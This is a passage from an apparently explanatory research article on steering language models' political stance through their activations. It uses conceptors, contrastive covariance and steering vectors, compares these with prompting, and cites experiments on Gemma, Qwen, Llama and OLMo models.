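The conceptor removed the neutral answers and strengthened the model's existing lean. With the instruction, the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning answers both rose slightly. The conceptor could help a researcher who wants a model to take clearer positions, but it can't move a left-leaning model to the right by itself. It is also counterproductive for someone who wants balanced answers.

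### Separating one issue from another

Conceptors can be combined by formula, which gives another way to reduce spillover between issues. The complement of a conceptor, I − C, keeps what C removes. To keep abortion while suppressing LGBTQ rights, the program combines the abortion conceptor A with the complement B of the LGBTQ conceptor:

(A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Suppose both act along the same set of directions. In one direction, A has a factor of 0.8 and the LGBTQ conceptor has 0.9, so B has 0.1 and the combination has about 0.10. In another direction, A also has 0.8 but the LGBTQ conceptor has 0.1, so B has 0.9 and the combination has about 0.73. The combination therefore mostly keeps the directions specific to abortion and mostly removes those the two issues share.

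Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with questions such as what the government's top priority should be. The average probability of an option about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, while that of an option about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22. With the abortion conceptor by itself, the average probability of the abortion option had been 0.25.

These are the best settings for each method, and the test measures the model's choice of subject more than the side it takes. To show that a method avoids spillover, an experiment would have to move the model's position on abortion without changing its position on LGBTQ rights.

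A follow-up by the same group suggests why a single political region may not be enough. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, learned 20 directions from tweets for and against four topics, then measured how much of the difference between supporters and opponents of a fifth topic lay within them. They did the same for sentiment with reviews from different domains:

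| Model | Political stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 84.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 30.3% | 42.7% |

In most models, about half of the difference on a new political topic lay outside the region learned from the other topics. Tweets and reviews differ in more than their subject, so politics may not be the only cause of the gap between the two columns. Still, the results for political topics fit the idea that stances on separate issues are only partly aligned.

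The follow-up also confirms that conceptors learned from opposing texts amplify both sides, and more consistently than conceptors learned from a concept's presence and absence. In generated text, the conceptors again had higher win ratios than controls that used average activations.

### Removing an unwanted topic

Contrastive covariance is a mathematical way to keep topics out of a political vector. A covariance matrix records how much the activations in a set of texts vary in each direction. Subtracting one matrix from another,

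Σ(political texts) − Σ(neutral texts)

leaves the directions that vary more in the political texts than in the neutral ones.

Suppose the first number in an activation encodes stance and the second encodes topic. Across left- and right-leaning texts on many topics, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 9. Principal component analysis of these texts alone would give topic as the main direction, because it varies most. Neutral texts on the same topics have variances of 1 and 9. Subtracting these from the first pair leaves 3 and 0, so stance becomes the direction with the most remaining variance.

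The subtraction only works if the neutral texts vary as much in topic as the political ones. If they covered fewer topics and had a topic variance of 4, the subtraction would leave 3 for stance and 5 for topic, and topic would come first again. The researcher also has to check which end of the direction is right-wing, as with a principal component.

The follow-up on conceptors includes a collection that would suit this method, with two opposing statements and two neutral ones for each of 24 policy topics. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used a topic-matched control to test whether their political regions captured only subject matter. Regions learned from political texts consistently did better than regions learned from the same number of neutral texts, which suggests that there is a political signal to isolate once topic is held constant.

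A researcher who knows the topic direction can remove it from the steering vector. Steering with the edited vector can still make the model bring up the topic, because later layers may turn the remaining direction partly into the topic direction, as in the example of brevity and confidence. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found in 2026 that making steering vectors orthogonal does not eliminate interference between behaviours. The edited vector therefore needs the same tests as any other.

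### Would a prompt do the job better?

For ordinary use, a prompt is the obvious thing to try first. In the test with Gemma 2 2B, the prompt "You are a republican" raised the share of right-leaning choices from 22% to 44%, without a vector, training texts or access to the activations. The best of many conceptor settings moved 14% of the choices to the left.

Prompting also tends to damage the writing less than steering does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* compares the two approaches on 50 behaviours and reports a coherence score of 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Sprejer and colleagues' comparison had a similar result. Weaker steering might narrow the gap, but it would also change the behaviour less.

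Prompting also has limits. When prompted to answer as a "republican", Gemma 2 2B still chose left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Some combinations of views are harder to produce than others, such as left-wing authoritarianism in Debevc and colleagues' test. A model can also refuse the role, as Llama 3.1 8B often did with Kabir and colleagues' conservative persona.

Prompting does not guarantee fewer side effects on content either. Anthropic's prompts about abortion also shifted the model's stance on immigration, about as much as steering did. In Korver and colleagues' study, right-wing role-play made models less accurate on sensitive questions.

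### When steering is still worth using

Steering offers finer control over strength than prompting because a steering strength can take any value. A person writing a prompt can choose between "somewhat conservative" and "very conservative", but the stronger wording may not have a stronger effect. In Anthropic's prompt test, the strongly anti-abortion instruction produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the general one. Within the safe range in the 67-behaviour study, the relationship between steering strength and scores was nearly linear, and fitting a curve explained only a little more of the variation. If political vectors behave the same way in that range, a researcher could measure the effect at two strengths and estimate the strength needed for a shift in between.

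A vector also adds no text to the conversation, so there is no instruction for the model to quote or for a user to find. This is useful in experiments because the steered and unsteered models receive the same text, so any difference in their answers must come from the intervention or from random sampling.

Prompting can't replace steering in research on how models represent politics. A prompt such as "answer as a conservative" may act through vocabulary, party identity, the model's inference about what the user wants, or all of these. Steering lets a researcher test one activation direction at a time.

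The two approaches can also be combined, since Bigelow and colleagues found that their effects on the log-odds add up. Suppose the log-odds of a right-leaning answer have to rise from −1 to 1, which raises its probability from 27% to 73%. If a prompt supplies half of that increase, the vector only has to supply the other half. By Taimeskhanov and colleagues' approximation, halving the steering strength would reduce the loss in prediction quality to about a quarter.

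That calculation assumes the prompt and the vector don't interfere, which may be wrong. In Zhang's experiment with presidential candidates, steering changed nothing under the liberal persona. A test on policy questions would need four conditions: no intervention, the prompt alone, the vector alone, and both together. The researcher would adjust the three interventions to produce the same change in stance at an acceptable level of coherence, then compare refusals, factual errors and changes in stance on other issues.
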